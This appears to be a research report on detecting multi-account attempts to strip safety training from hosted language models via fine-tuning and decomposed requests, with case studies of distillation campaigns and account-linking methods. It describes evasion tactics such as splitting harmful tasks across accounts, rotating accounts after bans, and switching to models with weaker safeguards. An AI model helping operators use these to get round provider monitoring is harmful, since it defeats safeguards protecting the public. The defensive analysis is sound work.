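# Detecting safety-removal attempts spread across many accounts on fine-tuning and inference APIs

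## Why checking one account at a time is not enough

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Providers (here, the companies that run the most capable models) mostly keep the models on their own computers and sell access through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a message over the internet and gets one back.

Customers can access a model in two main ways. An inference API lets them send prompts to the model as it is and receive answers. With a fine-tuning API, they upload a file of example prompts and the answers they want, and the provider trains a copy of its model further on that file. Each such request is called a fine-tuning job.

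Before selling a model, a provider gives it safety training, which teaches it to refuse requests for help with, for example, weapons or malicious software. People can get around this training in two ways, both of which count as safety removal. They can retrain the model, because its tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights (adjustable numbers) as everything else it has learned, and more training can weaken or remove it. They can also split a harmful task into requests that look harmless, which the model will usually answer because it refuses only what it recognises as harmful.

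An operator is the person or group behind a safety-removal attempt, and a campaign is everything the operator does towards one goal, across all their accounts. Providers' basic checks examine one prompt, one training file or one account at a time. Known campaigns have used many accounts, and an operator who does this can make each one look ordinary.

### What a provider can see

For an inference request, the provider has the prompt, the answer, the time and the account. How long it keeps them varies. OpenAI's Responses API, an interface for sending prompts, stores answers for 30 days by default, according to OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*. The provider cannot see what the customer then does with the answer.

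A fine-tuning job leaves a much fuller record. The customer must supply a training file and choose a base model and a training method. The file can contain as few as ten examples on OpenAI's API, though OpenAI suggests starting with fifty. OpenAI's record of a finished job also includes the organisation's identifier, the start and end times, the amount of text trained on, and settings such as the number of passes over the file. Most usefully, the provider keeps the finished model, because the customer receives only a name to call it by.

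*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an AI agent that inspects fine-tuning jobs. The agent is given the dataset, the model before training and the model after, so it can ask both models the same question and see whether training changed the answer.

Providers already run simpler checks. In documentation from March 2025, Microsoft described automatically screening the uploaded data, then simulating a conversation with the finished model before the customer may deploy it. OpenAI tests the finished model by category of harm and blocks it if too many answers in a category fail.

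These checks miss a lot even when the operator has only one account. Egler and colleagues collected eight published attacks whose datasets all passed content moderation because each training example was harmless on its own. Many of the resulting models also looked fairly safe when the researchers asked them a standard list of harmful questions. The harm appeared only when the researchers put the questions in the form the model had been trained to answer.

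### Splitting a task, and repeating a fine-tune

A decomposed request is a harmful task split into parts that each look harmless. For example, much of a malicious program is ordinary code, and a request for one ordinary function looks the same whoever sends it. The operator assembles the answers privately, without the provider's help, so it doesn't matter to the operator whether they came through one account or twenty.

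A monitor that checks one account at a time can miss misuse spread across several. Suppose a provider counts mildly suspicious requests and raises an alarm when any account reaches four. Twelve such requests from one account would trigger the alarm, but someone who split them evenly across six accounts would get the same twelve answers without triggering it. The provider could lower the limit to two, but mildly suspicious requests are only slightly more common in misuse than in ordinary use, so the alarm would also go off for many students and security engineers doing legitimate work.

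Fine-tuning cannot be split across accounts in the same way, because each job produces a separate model and the provider holds the weights. An operator who divides a dataset evenly among five accounts gets five slightly altered models and cannot combine them through the API. OpenAI lets a customer start a job from a model that an earlier job produced, so training can build up in stages, but those stages form a single chain that the provider can trace.

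An operator can spread the activity surrounding a fine-tuning job across several accounts. If an attempt fails because the provider blocks the model or the model still refuses, the operator can try again from another account with a slightly different file, leaving near-copies of one dataset across accounts. If the provider closes an account, the operator can open a new one and reuse the same data. The finished model may be queried weeks later, and the person querying it may not be the one who trained it. Egler and colleagues inspected jobs before deployment and left monitoring of this later use to future work.

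OpenAI tells customers which categories of harm a blocked model failed on, and Microsoft does not charge for a job that fails because of harmful training data. Both practices are reasonable for honest customers who have made a mistake, but they also make it easier for attackers to try again.

So the provider has to search each API differently. It looks for fine-tuning jobs that resemble one another, and for inference requests that fit together, even if they look nothing alike.

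### How to count a detector's mistakes

Any such search will miss some attacks and flag some innocent customers, and three rates measure how often. For example, Egler and colleagues ran the inspection agent 20 times on each of 13 fine-tuned models, eight of them attacks and five harmless, and had it give a risk score from 0 to 10 each time. The provider chooses the score that triggers an alarm. With all its tools and a threshold that allowed one false alarm per hundred audits of harmless models, the agent caught the attack in 56.2% of its audits of attack models.

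| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of attacks | 90 | 70 | 160 |
| Audits of harmless jobs | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| Total | 91 | 169 | 260 |

- **Recall** is the share of real attacks that the detector flags: 90 of 160, or about 56%.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that it flags: 1 of 100, or 1%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are real attacks: 90 of 91, or about 99%.

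The precision is high because attacks outnumbered harmless jobs in this test. It would be far lower on a real platform, where attacks are rare.

A lower threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, the same set-up caught 6.2% of attacks, or 10 of the 160. One harmless audit with a high score accounts for the difference between 10 catches and 90, so the exact figures are not very reliable. Five harmless models also poorly represent the variety of data that ordinary customers upload.

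As a rough calculation, suppose an operator submits five attack jobs from five accounts, and the detector has a 56.2% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance of catching all five is 0.562⁵, or about 6%. The operator needs only one model to get through, and has about a 94% chance of that.

Now suppose the provider knows that a single operator is behind the five accounts. The chance that the same detector misses every job is 0.438 to the fifth power, or less than 2%. In more than 98% of cases, the provider gets at least one alarm and, because it has linked the accounts, can go back over the operator's other four jobs.

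Real attempts would not be independent. A near-copy of a file that escaped detection will probably escape too, and a near-copy of one that was caught will probably be caught, which lowers both the 94% and the 98%. Grouping also raises the risk of flagging honest customers. A customer with five honest jobs, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, has nearly a 5% chance of at least one. If the provider has wrongly linked that customer to other people, they come under suspicion too.

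### Who still offers fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing self-serve fine-tuning on its API, which Egler and colleagues used to train all 13 of their models. On 7 May 2026 it barred organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job from starting one. On 2 July it extended the ban to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can create jobs until 6 January 2027.

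Fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini have until 14 January 2027, eight days after OpenAI stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs, though OpenAI has not ruled out letting some developers buy dedicated capacity to run them for longer.

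OpenAI has not presented these changes as a safety measure. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email in which the company told developers that its newer models follow instructions much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". Even so, the May restriction means that an operator can no longer open a new organisation at OpenAI and start training, but would need one with a history of fine-tuning.

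Other large providers still offer fine-tuning. Google's developer service, the Gemini API, has had no tunable model since May 2025, according to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, but the company has been adding the feature to its cloud platform for businesses. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* for June 2026 list previews of supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google also previewed reinforcement fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash that month. The customer supplies a rule for scoring the model's answers, so a provider checking the job has to inspect the rule as well as the prompts. By September, customers could set up such jobs from a web console.

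As of June 2026, Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models on its own cloud, planned to keep GPT-4.1 available for fine-tuning until at least 14 April 2027 and to run the fine-tuned models until 14 October 2027. Customers would then be able to fine-tune an OpenAI model through Microsoft for months after OpenAI itself stops offering fine-tuning.

Amazon Web Services offers fine-tuning through Bedrock, its service for hosted models. *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists several of Amazon's Nova models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Nova 2 Lite, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B.

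Many of the models customers can fine-tune are small or old. The Claude model on Amazon's list dates from March 2024, GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and Google's two models are from its lighter Flash range. Going by these lists, providers mostly sell their strongest models for inference only.

### Models that no provider watches

Anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it on their own hardware or a rented machine, where no provider sees the data, the training job or the prompts that follow. Sawers notes that OpenAI's decision does not change this. Methods that need little compute still work, such as LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone.

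Several models on Amazon's lists, including Llama 3.1, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20B, are open-weight. If AWS catches an operator removing the safety training from Llama 3.1 and closes the account, the operator can download the model and finish the removal outside AWS.

Detection on a hosted API protects, roughly, the capabilities that the hosted model has and the best downloadable model lacks. If the two models are close, a good detector mostly hinders people who lack the skill or hardware to train a model themselves. That is still useful, because uploading a file is much easier than running a training job. If the hosted model is well ahead, the detector can keep the operator of the accounts from getting help that is unavailable elsewhere.

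By that measure, decomposed requests probably deserve more attention from safety teams now than fine-tuning jobs, because they work against the strongest models on sale. They are also harder to reconstruct in full, because an operator can give the easy parts of a task to an open-weight model and send the provider only the parts that need the stronger one. The provider may then have only a fragment of the task, even if it has correctly linked the operator's accounts.

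## What known multi-account campaigns looked like

Most of the large multi-account campaigns that providers have disclosed were attempts to copy a model's abilities, not to remove its safety training. They are still useful evidence of how people behave with hundreds or thousands of accounts, and several disclosures include enough figures to work out how busy each account was.

### Copying a model through its API

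The copying technique is called distillation. A developer trains a weaker model (the student) to imitate a strong model's (the teacher's) answers to a large set of prompts. Companies often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI uses the term "adversarial distillation" for systematically distilling someone else's model without permission.

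Most prompts in such a campaign are ones the teacher model would answer for anyone. The operators described in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) mainly wanted examples of coding, tool use and step-by-step reasoning. A filter for harmful content would catch very little of this traffic.

Anthropic expects that a copy made this way will probably lack the original's safeguards. In a September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, it also said that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either, but it gave no figures for this finding. If the finding is right, an operator could get a capable model that refuses less than the original without ever asking the original a harmful question.

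The US government has also said that distillation strips out guardrails, but its concern was political slant, which has little to do with weapons or malicious software. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers a memo by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who was worried about guardrails that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

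### How busy each account was

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its answer) from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, which works out to an average of at least 3,400 exchanges each, well above the overall average.

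Anthropic reported a later, larger case in a 10 June letter to the US Senate Banking Committee, accusing Alibaba, the maker of the Qwen models, of stealing its AI capabilities. It counted around 28.8 million exchanges from about 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). That is about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day.

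The daily figure is probably too low. Providers close accounts as they find them and operators open new ones, so many of the 25,000 accounts were probably active for only part of the period. If a typical account lasted three days, it would have made about 380 exchanges a day.

Anthropic's September report gives a later count for Alibaba of over 151 million exchanges between May and July. This period overlaps with the one covered by the earlier count, so the two totals shouldn't be added together. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account.

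OpenAI's case from July 2026 looks very different. OpenAI saw about 16,000 requests of one kind from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, or about four per user, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Reasoning Extraction Campaign Linked to Moonshot AI Associates* (2026). OpenAI then found related prompts from more than 15,000 users and shut the campaign down on 28 July. The average of four includes only requests that fitted the pattern OpenAI was looking for, and the same users may have sent many others.

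Anthropic's September report also gives account figures for three smaller operations. Moonshot passed its own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as its Kimi model's. Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, used Claude to clean up reasoning it had already copied. Xiaomi replayed its users' conversations with its own models through Claude to make training data.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Period | Requests per account | Per account per day |
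|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, together | over 16 million | about 24,000 | not stated | 670 | unknown |
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | about 25,000 | 45 days | 1,150 | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 day | 850 | 850 |
| Zhipu, June | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | 2,800 | 280 |
| Xiaomi, March to April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 days | 270 | 13 |
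| Moonshot, relayed requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | 56 | 6 |
| OpenAI's July case | 16,000 | over 4,000 | 2 days | 4 | 2 |

The last two columns are rough estimates, calculated by dividing the published totals. The Zhipu row assumes that the 273 accounts were used for all of the clean-up work and nothing else. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same ten days, so the true figure could be nearer 11,000 exchanges per account.

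The busiest accounts in the table made about 850 requests a day, roughly 400 times as many as the quietest, which made about two. Even 850 a day isn't obviously suspicious, because a coding agent sends a new request for every step and can make hundreds in an afternoon. Many ordinary customers make far more than two a day.

In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. Among other things, they recommend watching for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a large business. Those checks might well have caught Alibaba's accounts at their peak, but they would probably have missed the users in OpenAI's case unless those users were also using their accounts heavily for something else.

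### What gave the accounts away

For its February cases, Anthropic used internet addresses, infrastructure and request metadata (the technical details sent with a prompt). Other companies that had seen the same operators on their own platforms confirmed some of the findings.

DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic thought DeepSeek was spreading the work across accounts to get more requests through and avoid detection, but spreading work evenly makes the accounts resemble one another. Moonshot used several types of account and routes to Claude, and Anthropic says this variety made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation.

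Anthropic was already watching MiniMax's campaign when it released a new Claude model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to that model. A large group of accounts switching together is stronger evidence of coordination than one customer switching quickly, since many people try a new model on its first day.

The prompts were often the strongest clue. One example from Anthropic asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and base its insights on real data with complete reasoning. Anyone might write that, but Anthropic saw variations on such prompts tens of thousands of times, from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

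OpenAI also used repeated prompts to trace the activity from 4,000 users to 15,000. This kind of link can mislead because people copy prompts from each other, so two strangers who found the same text on a forum would look connected. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI has said it is unclear whether all the activity was related.

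Operators try to hide the more obvious links between their accounts. Anthropic found that one pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through home internet addresses. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Such a sudden move is also a clue that the pools are connected, if the provider is monitoring both when it happens.

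NSA, CISA and FBI say that the companies behind these campaigns spread their requests over several providers and also went through cloud platforms and aggregators, which are services that offer many companies' models through one connection. Aggregators automatically obscure details about the user. Some operators had software that switched to another route whenever a provider blocked one. A single provider therefore sees only part of such a campaign and lacks some of the most useful metadata, which is why the agencies want AI companies to compare what they find.

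### Resellers and stolen accounts

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies it accused mostly reached the model through resellers. Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it, within hours according to Just Security, a law and policy publication.

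Resellers make it much harder to interpret a group of linked accounts. If a provider correctly works out that one organisation controls all 20,000 accounts in a reseller's network, it has identified the reseller but not its customers. Those customers could include a distillation campaign, someone writing malware and many people who just wanted cheap access to a good model, so the provider can infer almost nothing about the rest of the network's traffic from one suspicious request.

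Different campaigns can also share accounts. Anthropic found that some accounts carrying Alibaba's traffic also passed on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Moonshot's relayed requests are harder still to judge by their content, because they came from real people doing real work. One of them, an engineer building an internal system for a Chinese state-owned company, had no way of knowing that the requests were going to Claude. A detector for artificial or repetitive prompts would find little to flag in each request.

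The copying company doesn't always need to send prompts itself. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, and Anthropic infers that it did so to collect the reseller's customers' exchanges. In both cases, the traffic the provider sees comes from ordinary users of an intermediary.

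Stolen API keys create the opposite problem, because two operators share one account. An API key is the secret code that a customer's software uses to identify itself. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacker attacked European political parties and media organisations for a month using only stolen keys. The hacker's software rotated between the keys so that its requests blended in with those of the real owners. Linking whole accounts doesn't help much here, because the provider has to notice that part of an account's traffic doesn't belong with the rest. Closing the account would also cut off the customer whose key was stolen.

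### How sure the attributions are

Shared payments, synchronised traffic and repeated prompts are good evidence that somebody coordinated a group of accounts, but they don't show which company was responsible.

Anthropic relied largely on metadata to attribute the campaigns to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It also checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against the company's published product plans. Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in all three attributions, but it has not published the metadata, so outsiders can't check the most important step.

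OpenAI claims less, attributing only a "core cluster" of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence, and the company told him it was withholding further information for security reasons. That is reasonable, since revealing the clues it used would help future operators avoid detection, but it means readers can't check the attribution themselves.

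The NSA, CISA and FBI name six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. All but StepFun are also among the seven in Anthropic's September report. The agencies add that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. Some of their details look unreliable. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, months after R1 came out. This is a reason not to rely on the agencies' lists of models, though it doesn't show that they are wrong about DeepSeek.

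eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on 9 September, saying that they lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique. The ministry's description of distillation is true, and Anthropic and the agencies both accept it, but it doesn't answer the accusation about fake accounts.

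The accusers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have interests of their own. They compete with the companies they name, and Anthropic also used its February post to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Just Security treats an OpenAI disclosure to a congressional committee as corroborating Anthropic's findings about DeepSeek. The disclosure adds some support because the two companies watch different platforms, but it falls well short of an independent check.

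The campaigns probably did use large, coordinated networks of fake accounts, but the exact totals and the companies named are less certain. A safety team can act on coordinated accounts without knowing which company is paying for them.

### Campaigns with a directly harmful purpose

Anthropic's September report also covers misuse unrelated to copying models, which involved far fewer accounts. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. Their software requested the same batch each time: 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, which implies about 100 batches, or three to four per account. With so few batches each, the accounts stand out only when compared with one another, because all 29 asked for the same odd combination.

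Other influence operations each used a single account. Anthropic traced a network of about 70 fake news websites to one account, and it removed one account each for a Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic and an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia. Many accounts are useful to an operator who needs high volume or keeps getting banned, but other operators may need only one.

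A fraud involving fake dating apps needed a large volume of messages, and Claude wrote about 2.36 million in two weeks for invented people on the apps. The operator accessed Claude through resellers and many throwaway organisations. The instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. Anthropic says no single exchange revealed the deception or how the apps made money, so a monitor reading one conversation at a time would have had great difficulty recognising the fraud.

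In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed its best-known case of this kind, an espionage campaign in which a suspected state-sponsored group used AI to carry out cyberattacks autonomously. By September 2026, Anthropic was seeing the same method in every class of attacker it investigated. In one later operation, run by Chinese-speaking hackers probably based in Changsha, a lead AI agent divided the scouting and exploitation of networks among many other agents running in parallel.

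That is effectively a decomposed request, and the splitting was automatic. Legitimate software agents split up their work in the same way, so a provider can't treat splitting alone as suspicious.

### What carries over to safety removal

Someone who wants help with a weapon can get access in almost all the same ways as a company that wants training data, including through the same resellers, throwaway emails and stolen keys. Evidence about payments, timing and replacement accounts should therefore be useful against both.

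A distillation campaign needs many answers to train a student model, and Anthropic lists massive volume and highly repetitive prompts among its hallmarks. But an operator who splits a request into parts may need only a few dozen answers, each to a different question. A detector that looks for the same prompt repeated thousands of times would miss this.

OpenAI's July case is probably the closest of these to safety removal. The operators used a recognisable kind of prompt to try to extract the model's internal reasoning, which OpenAI had deliberately protected. People who share a working way around a model's refusals would leave a similar trace, with a few requests from each of many users, but only while they reuse the method without changing it much.

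Operators may be easier to spot while they are still looking for a method. Anthropic describes one company that sent over twelve thousand test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, and the company then used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. A provider that tracks refused and blocked requests across accounts might notice the testing before the larger campaign begins.

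Operators also switch to models with weaker safeguards. Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Zhipu's employees gave up and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. So when a campaign stops, its operator may only have moved to an older model or a competitor's.

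According to Anthropic and OpenAI, all of these campaigns worked through prompts and answers. When the operators trained models on what they had collected, they did so on their own machines, where the provider couldn't see it. None of the cases shows someone submitting near-copies of a training file to a provider's fine-tuning API from several accounts.

The lack of published multi-account fine-tuning campaigns is weak evidence that nobody runs them, because most published cases come from Anthropic, which has very little fine-tuning to watch. For now, the evidence on hostile fine-tuning jobs comes mainly from attacks that researchers built, such as the eight that Egler and colleagues tested. Those attacks show what a hostile job can look like, but we can learn little from them about how a real operator would spread such jobs across accounts.

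## Working out which accounts belong together

Account linking means estimating which accounts the same operator runs. Providers can rarely be certain of a link, because they can see only what each account did and what its owner entered at sign-up.

### Why one party can pose as many

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a large open system can't prevent such attacks without a trusted body that checks identities, except under unrealistic conditions.

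Without such a body, two strangers can prove that they are different people only by doing something that one person couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can therefore pass as ten people. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can use the same computer for each one and pass as any number of people. Letting accepted members vouch for new ones doesn't help either, because an attacker with enough accepted identities can vouch for as many more as they want.

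People sign up to an AI provider one at a time, so the same person can pass a sign-up test more than once. However, the provider is a central body that can check identities. In April 2026 Anthropic said it would ask some new customers for a government ID and a live selfie, according to the identity-software company Okta. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* reports that Anthropic also strengthened verification for account types it considers high-risk, including educational and research accounts. These checks establish who opened an account, but somebody else may use it later.

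Many services rely on weaker evidence, such as a payment card or phone number, and so depend on identity checks by a bank or phone company. Douceur warned that an unrelated change elsewhere can undermine this reliance. The paper's example was a storage system that identified computers partly by their internet addresses while engineers were proposing a privacy feature that would make new addresses easy to get. Virtual payment cards cause a similar problem for a provider that treats each card as a separate person.

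*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tests a defence that stores a user's earlier requests, and notes that an attacker could evade it by rotating accounts. It suggests stronger identity or payment checks to make disposable identities harder to get. Okta recommends requiring a passkey, a login credential tied to the user's device, because it hasn't seen passkeys in any sign-up fraud it tracks. But Okta sells passkey software, and fraudsters may have had little reason to deal with passkeys while few services require them at sign-up.

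### What can link two accounts

The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Link | Cost to the operator of varying it | How often innocent people share it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | Moderate, but low with virtual cards | Rarely, except within companies and families |
| Device | Low to moderate | Rarely for a personal laptop, often for shared computers and cloud servers |
| Network address | Low | Very often |
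| Sign-up pattern | Low | Often for one detail, rarely for an unusual combination |
| Timing | Moderate, because spreading requests out slows the campaign | Often, because of working hours and scheduled jobs |
| Similar prompts or files | Low for the wording, higher for the purpose | Often for templates, rarely for long original text |

A shared network address is stronger evidence that accounts belong together when fewer people use it. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) examined one day of Facebook logins in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* and found that most addresses had fewer than 100 users, but a few had more than 100,000. Operators can also get many addresses. The two million malicious accounts in the same study used about 1.2 million. Residential proxies, which route traffic through people's home connections, make addresses even less useful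 as evidence because they often have little or no history of abuse.

Email domains are weak evidence that accounts belong together, because many unrelated people use the same providers. Most of the malicious Facebook accounts used large services such as Yahoo, Hotmail and Gmail. Sign-up details are more useful when compared across a whole group. *Detecting Clusters of Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks* describes a classifier that judges all the accounts in a cluster together, since any one of them may have a realistic name and a believable profile.

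Similar wording is becoming less useful for linking accounts because a language model can rewrite a prompt with almost no effort. *TeleTwin* (2026), which studies coordinated messaging on Telegram, argues that language models make it easy to avoid older signs of coordination, such as many accounts pushing the same content at once. An operator who rewords every prompt still has to ask for the same kind of help, so a provider could match accounts by the purpose of their prompts instead, but this will also match many more innocent customers.

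### Adding up the evidence

A provider can combine links using odds. It starts with the odds, before any evidence, that two accounts share an operator. It then multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio for each link, which is how many times more common the link is between accounts with the same operator than between accounts with different operators.

Before any evidence is considered, the odds that two accounts share an operator are very low. A platform with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs. If one operator runs 1,000 of the accounts and everyone else has only one, about 500,000 pairs share an operator, so the odds are about 1 to 1,000,000.

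Suppose two accounts use the same network, are active at the same times and send near-identical prompts. With made-up likelihood ratios of 50, 20 and 200, the odds become:

1/1,000,000 × 50 × 20 × 200 = 0.2

The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, which here is 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or about 17%. If the accounts also share a payment card, with a ratio of 10,000, the odds rise to 2,000 and the probability to about 99.95%.

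Accounts in small campaigns are much harder to link. If the operator had 20 accounts instead of 1,000, the starting odds that two accounts belong together would be about 1 to 2.6 billion, and all four links combined would raise the probability to only 43%. This matters because safety removal may not need many accounts.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the links are independent, meaning that two unrelated accounts on the same network are no more likely than any other unrelated pair to share timing or prompts. This is often false. For example, students in one class may use the university's network, start an assignment at the same hour and paste in the same instructions.

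For example, suppose the three links occur in 50%, 40% and 20% of same-operator pairs, and in 1%, 2% and 0.1% of unrelated pairs. Those rates give the ratios above. If the links are independent, all three appear together in one unrelated pair in 5 million. Now suppose one unrelated pair in 100,000 consists of two classmates who share all three links. The rate of each link on its own barely changes, but all three now occur together about 50 times as often in unrelated pairs. The probability that the two accounts share an operator falls from 17% to about 0.4%.

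Even a shared payment card can mislead in this way. Suppose half of same-operator pairs share a card, and so do a tenth of the classmate pairs, because their department pays for both accounts. The probability that a pair with all four links has the same operator is then about 2%, not 99.95%. A provider can avoid much of this error by measuring how often whole combinations of links occur among accounts whose ownership it already knows. If it has too little data for that, it can treat closely related links as one piece of evidence.

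### Accounts that act together in time

Social networks had to find coordinated accounts at scale well before AI providers did. Cao and colleagues built SynchroTrap, which Facebook and Instagram used to find accounts that repeatedly did the same things at about the same time. It works as follows:

1. Separate the activity by type, such as logging in or liking a page.
2. Record each action as an account, a time and an object. The object is either where the action came from, such as a network address, or what it was aimed at, such as a page.
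3. Match two accounts' actions if they involve the same object and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour.
4. Divide the number of matches by the number of distinct actions the two accounts made between them. If each account logs in ten times and eight logins match, their similarity is 8 ÷ 12, or 67%.
5. Link every pair above a chosen similarity, and treat all accounts connected by links as one cluster.

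SynchroTrap compares only accounts that share an object, which makes the computation manageable. In August 2013 it found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples and judged over 99% of the sampled accounts to be malicious. Facebook's other defences had missed about 1.9 million of the accounts SynchroTrap found.

The high precision came partly from ignoring small groups. Facebook discarded clusters of fewer than 200 accounts, so SynchroTrap would have missed a campaign using 20. These results also don't show its recall, because nobody knows how many malicious accounts it missed.

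Cao and colleagues also proved a limit on how many accounts can share an object without detection, but it is far too loose to be useful. For a week of one-hour windows, it allows more than 10⁴⁹ accounts per address. In practice, the cost of extra addresses and the need to meet deadlines make it hard for operators to spread their actions out.

*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier Facebook system for finding groups of accounts that liked the same pages at about the same times. The system starts from a randomly chosen Like and gathers the accounts that liked that page at about the same time. It checks which other pages those accounts have in common and when they liked them, then updates the group to the accounts that best fit the pattern. It repeats these steps several times, and an account can qualify even if it misses a few of the pages.

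Each page has its own time window, so an operator can't avoid detection by waiting a month between pages. In the paper's example, the alarm goes off when 20 accounts like the same five pages, with the Likes on each page falling within a week. An operator with 1,000 accounts could use them all on the first four pages, but could then add only about three Likes a day to each further page without triggering the alarm. Limiting each account separately would restrict the operator much less, because the operator could keep adding accounts.

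Investigators checked 22 randomly chosen clusters and found deceit behind all of them, but only five involved fake accounts. Malicious browser extensions caused 13, and the other four came from malware, stolen passwords or tricking users. The system had correctly found coordination, but in 17 of the 22 clusters the accounts belonged to real people who had been tricked or whose accounts had been hijacked.

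SynchroTrap probably suits an AI provider better than CopyCatch, which assumes that an account performs each action only once. The shared object could be a network address, a prompt template or a training file. Neither method requires any single request to look harmful, which helps when a harmful task is split into harmless-looking requests. *EVILCOHORT* (2015) also identified accounts controlled by botnets, networks of hijacked computers, even when the accounts posted nothing malicious.

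These methods have little to match when an operator asks a different question from each account at unrelated times. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, start from the accounts' combined effect instead. They first look for periods when a product's ratings differ from their usual distribution, then score each account by how often it took part in such periods. An AI provider might do the same with hours when unusually many requests concern one sensitive topic.

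A test of the method added artificial accounts to historical Amazon reviews. With the least reuse of accounts, the method's score did no better than chance at telling manipulators from ordinary reviewers. With more reuse, a randomly chosen manipulator scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary reviewer 79.7% of the time. The method doesn't cover operators who discard each account after one use.

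### Dense blocks of shared resources

Another approach is to draw a graph with a line from each account to each thing it uses or acts on, such as a card or an address. An operator who reuses a limited supply of cards, addresses and templates creates a group of accounts and resources with unusually many lines between them.

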